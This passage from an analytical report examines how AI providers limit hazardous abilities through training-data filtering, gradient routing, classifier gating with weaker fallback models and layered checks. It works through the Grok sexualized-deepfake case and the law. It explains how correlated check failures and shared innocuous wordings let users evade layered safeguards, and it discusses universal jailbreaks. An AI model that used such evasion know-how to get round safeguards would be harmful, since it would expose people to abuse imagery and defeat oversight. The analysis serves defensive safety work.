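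They also tried adding their branches to a model that had already trained on everything, then retraining it on all the original data. The retrained model still drew none of the excluded classes when prompts named them, but it drew 86% of the permitted ones correctly, compared with 91% when the branches were there from the start. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar method to language models. It adds new subnetworks to a finished model, moves the hazardous knowledge into them, and then deletes them. The model still needs a light round of RMU afterward to remove hazardous knowledge left in the original parameters.

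Even a developer who knows the excluded class in advance may be unable to separate it cleanly. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible with any method when the permitted and excluded abilities overlap substantially. Cloud and colleagues claim only that gradient routing could remove an ability with less damage to related abilities, since some damage may be unavoidable.

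## Deployed systems: what providers do and what has happened

Providers deploy models without a method that cleanly separates two closely related kinds of content, so most of them choose a boundary that is easier to draw. Some exclude a much broader class of content than the one that worries them. Others make the model worse at a subject and accept that much of the ability remains, or keep the ability and place other programs between the model and the user.

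### Excluding all sexual content

Runway makes tools for generating pictures and video. In *Our Approach to Child Safety*, McDowell (2026) says that the company screens its training data to remove all sexual content, whether it shows adults or minors. It uses classifiers, a language model, and hash matching, which recognizes known abuse images by a short code computed from each file.

To follow Thorn's advice on separating training data, Runway excludes adult content, whereas Creţu and colleagues excluded pictures of children. Runway's boundary is easier to apply because the filter doesn't have to distinguish 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, but customers can't use its models for lawful adult content.

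McDowell doesn't say how much sexual content the filter misses, or how often the finished models still produce it. Runway also scans user uploads, looks for attempts to create abuse material, reviews flagged content by hand and permanently bans offenders. In 2025 it sent 516 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organization that collects them. This number is weak evidence about the models, because a report may concern an image a user uploaded.

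### Trimming a subject from later training

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight language model released in October 2026, excellent at programming but less useful for hacking. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

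So the cuts took away about a sixth of the improvement over K3. They may not have taken away more because the model had already learned a great deal before Moonshot made them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, so the cuts can only have affected the additional training. The cuts were a weaker measure than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where the researchers filtered the data from the start.

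The other likely reason is that programming and hacking overlap heavily. A model can learn most of what it needs to exploit a flaw from ordinary software work, and K3.1 Pro is very good at that work. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Determining whether the cuts reduced its programming skill would also require the uncut version's score on that test.

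Moonshot aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models can do, a more modest goal than exclusion. By its own measure it succeeded, since DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, between the cut and uncut versions. This policy is defensible for a single release, but if every developer measures itself against the best open model already available, the limit can keep rising.

### Keeping the ability behind classifiers

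Anthropic left the dangerous abilities in place when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Separate classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user is told.

Anthropic drew a very wide boundary in biology for Fable 5, sending most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. Its earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons, and the company was no longer sure that this was enough. A narrower boundary was hard to draw. For example, the underlying model could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which helps researchers design gene therapies but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic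 had not explicitly trained the model for this task, and a developer who doesn't foresee an ability will struggle to decide which training documents to filter out.

Falling back to a weaker model makes such a wide boundary tolerable. When a harmless request is flagged, the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal, so the provider can set the classifiers to flag anything doubtful. Anthropic says that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure is an average, and a biologist may trigger the classifiers all day even if a novelist never does.

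This design also lets the provider set different limits for different users. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards lifted. Selected cybersecurity organizations get it without the cybersecurity classifiers, and Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version without the biology and chemistry classifiers. A model that had never learned these subjects couldn't help the users who are allowed to ask about them.

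The test results are good but don't yield a failure rate. In an outside partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with no harmful single requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 publicly known techniques for evading safeguards. The announcement doesn't include the number of requests, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on *r*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Outside testers also spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short initial test.

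Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. To help detect them, it keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. This also helps it find attacks spread over many requests, which filters that check one conversation at a time are known to miss.

### How the layers work together

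On a typical closed service, a request filter checks the prompt and any uploaded picture. If the request passes, the model may still refuse it or fail to carry it out. An output classifier then checks the result and can catch a forbidden picture produced by a harmless-looking request. The tests on combinations showed that image filters vary greatly in how much they catch.

An age check estimates the age of the person using the service, not of anyone in the picture, so it can keep pornography away from a 15-year-old but can't stop an adult from requesting abuse material. Each blocked attempt leaves a record, which the provider can use to close the account or report its owner before a later attempt succeeds.

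Suppose a service has three checks, one on the request, one in the model and one on the output, and each on its own lets through 5% of forbidden requests. If the checks fail independently, a forbidden request has a one in 8,000 chance (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05) of getting past all three. Suppose also that the provider closes an account after 20 attempts.

Suppose that 2% of forbidden requests use unusual wording that gets past each check 90% of the time. The checks do slightly better on all other requests, so each still misses 5% overall, and a provider testing them one at a time would see no difference. But unusually worded requests that get past all three checks make up 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.5%, of all forbidden requests.

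| How the checks fail | Success per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance | Chance of success within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 8,000 | about 24,000 | 0.25% |
| Together on 2% of requests | 1 in 68 | 204 | 26% |
| All on exactly the same requests | 1 in 20 | 59 | 64% |
| As in the second row, but the user sends only the unusual requests | 73% | 3 | nearly 100% |

The second service is more than 100 times worse than the first, although its individual checks are equally good. The result in the last row is worse still, because attackers don't choose their wording at random. Once someone finds a wording that works and shares it, the 5% figures no longer apply.

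Checks are more likely to fail together if they examine the same thing. Two filters that search the prompt for certain words will miss the same paraphrase. A classifier that examines only the finished picture is unaffected by the wording, so its mistakes should be less related to the filters' mistakes. A provider can measure how often checks fail together by sending the requests that defeat one check to the next, instead of testing each check on a fresh sample.

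Adding checks also blocks more harmless requests. If each of the three checks wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, independently of the others, the service blocks about 3% of them.

Nearly all of these measures stop working when someone downloads the weights, since a person running the model at home can leave out the filters and has no account to close. Constantin notes that nobody can recall an open model either. Only the safeguards inside the model remain, and Kimi K3's did very little. British and American government testers examined it before the planned release of its weights, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that its safeguards didn't block the development of exploits or other offensive operations.

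### Grok and the sexualized pictures

The best-documented failure of a deployed system involves Grok, xAI's chatbot, which also runs inside the social network X. The fullest official account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

xAI's rules banned the sexualization of children and pornographic depictions of real people. But the commissioner found that the terms of use didn't seem to forbid sexualized pictures of people who had agreed to them, and neither company had any process for checking consent. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes Grok as deliberately exploring "edgier narratives".

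In late December 2025, xAI added a button that let people on X use Grok to edit pictures, including those posted by others. Within days, users were making sexualized pictures of real women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Another nonprofit, AI Forensics, examined over 20,000 images from around the new year. More than half contained people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The commissioner took no position on the exact volume.

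Grok had layered safeguards. xAI told the commissioner that it already filtered requests and outputs, moderated content and checked pictures against lists of known abuse material. Some classifiers looked for specific keywords, and the companies said "adversarial users" got around the safeguards with innocuous wording. That resembles the second row of the table, where one kind of request defeats several checks at once. However, the published findings don't establish which check failed or whether all of them were running.

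xAI had also judged the risk of occasional sexualized deepfakes to be low, partly because it limited how many requests people could make without logging in. It hadn't considered that a large number of users might do this at the same time. The arithmetic of repeated attempts looks different from the provider's side. A success rate of one in 8,000 protects well against one person making 20 attempts, but a million attempts a day would still produce about 125 forbidden pictures.

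The companies say they became aware of the problem on 28 December. On 8 January, xAI stopped the Grok account on X from making sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people and limited that account's image generation to paying subscribers. It extended the ban on these deepfakes to its other versions of Grok on 14 January. By then, the share of AI Forensics' sample showing people in minimal clothing had fallen to about 10%.

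In March, X reported that these and other measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half. The commissioner objected that nobody knew the original total. xAI gave no comparable figures for the standalone app and website, and said it had no reliable method for counting the harmful pictures made there. X reported removing 126 posts after complaints from users in Canada, but that count depends on what people noticed and reported.

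All these figures include only the pictures that got through, not the failed attempts. If users made 4 million forbidden requests to get 3 million pictures, the safeguards stopped only a quarter of the requests, but if they made 300 million, the safeguards stopped 99%. The published figures are consistent with either case, so nobody can calculate *r* from them. A lack of scandals at another company is also weak evidence that its safeguards are better, because fewer people may have tried to defeat them.

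The commissioner concluded in June 2026 that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law and had not shown that their newer safeguards worked. He recommended suspending the image generator until they could show this. They declined, but promised quarterly statistical reports and yearly outside audits, which could supply some of the missing numbers. His office acknowledges in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) that he cannot issue orders.

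That same month, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). This is clear evidence of poor removal but weaker evidence about what the generator still produces, because a picture can stay online long after someone made it.

Other regulators have not finished their investigations. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened one in January. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) still listed it as open in October, with no findings yet on illegal content. Ofcom did find one faulty layer, X's age gate, which in certain circumstances let accounts that hadn't proved their age see pornography. The fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it. The European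 Commission is also investigating. Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports under European law mentioned Grok.

The companies argue that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that the company was also facing lawsuits in which the plaintiffs argue the opposite. The commissioner rejected the companies' argument because they built the tool, host it and make money from it.

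He also thought that strong safeguards at launch could probably have prevented the harm while keeping the image editor useful. That seems right for most of the 3 million pictures, since xAI evidently hadn't tried very hard to prevent them. Vergnolle cites a report that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. But Grok is a poor test of what a determined provider could achieve, and the research on combinations suggests that the last few percent of these pictures would be much harder to stop.

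### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode" for erotic conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the company delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. OpenAI said it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and the existing restrictions still applied.

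The plan depended on telling adult users from minors, and OpenAI has since used age estimation for another purpose. In August 2026 it began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a stricter version of ChatGPT, which avoids romantic language (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Two months later, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the nonprofit Common Sense Media had tested this version and found that its safeguards didn't work as promised.

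A provider that allows adult *pictures* also has to consider how old the people in them look, even if its users mean no harm. *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models* tested six prominent image models with prompts that specified adults. All six produced some people whom age-estimation software classified as underage, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image produced the highest shares. The software certainly misjudges some adults, so the true rate may be lower. But a provider would probably have to check its own outputs with similar software, which would make similar errors.

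### What the law demands

The European ban on "nudification", or making intimate images of real people without their consent, has applied since 2 December 2026. Simões (2026), in *Criar nudez falsa com IA já é ilegal na Europa*, connects the ban to the Grok affair.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it hadn't enforced the ones it had. Its Digital Services Act already required X to identify and reduce the risks of its own service. She has a point about Grok, where regulators could have acted sooner. But those duties apply to very large platforms, while a ban on the systems themselves can also reach the many nudification apps that are small.

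In the Canadian findings, a rule about consent becomes a rule about what a picture shows. The commissioner accepted that checking consent may be impractical on a social network or a free chatbot, and concluded that the companies should therefore have prevented sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people altogether. This rule blocks some lawful pictures, but software can at least try to detect violations of it.

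British law requires "proportionate" measures to keep people from encountering illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Platforms must also assess the risks in advance and take such content down quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. "Proportionate" has no numerical threshold, like "reliably" in the European ban, so a provider can't tell from the wording alone whether one success in 8,000 attempts would be good enough.

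Providers also face limits on measuring that number. McDowell says that Runway tests its models before release "to the extent legally permissible", so the law still restricted such testing in May 2026. For intimate images of adults, testers can use pictures of adult volunteers who consent. Nobody can give that consent for a child, so a developer has to estimate the rate from indirect tests, such as tests with harmless proxies.
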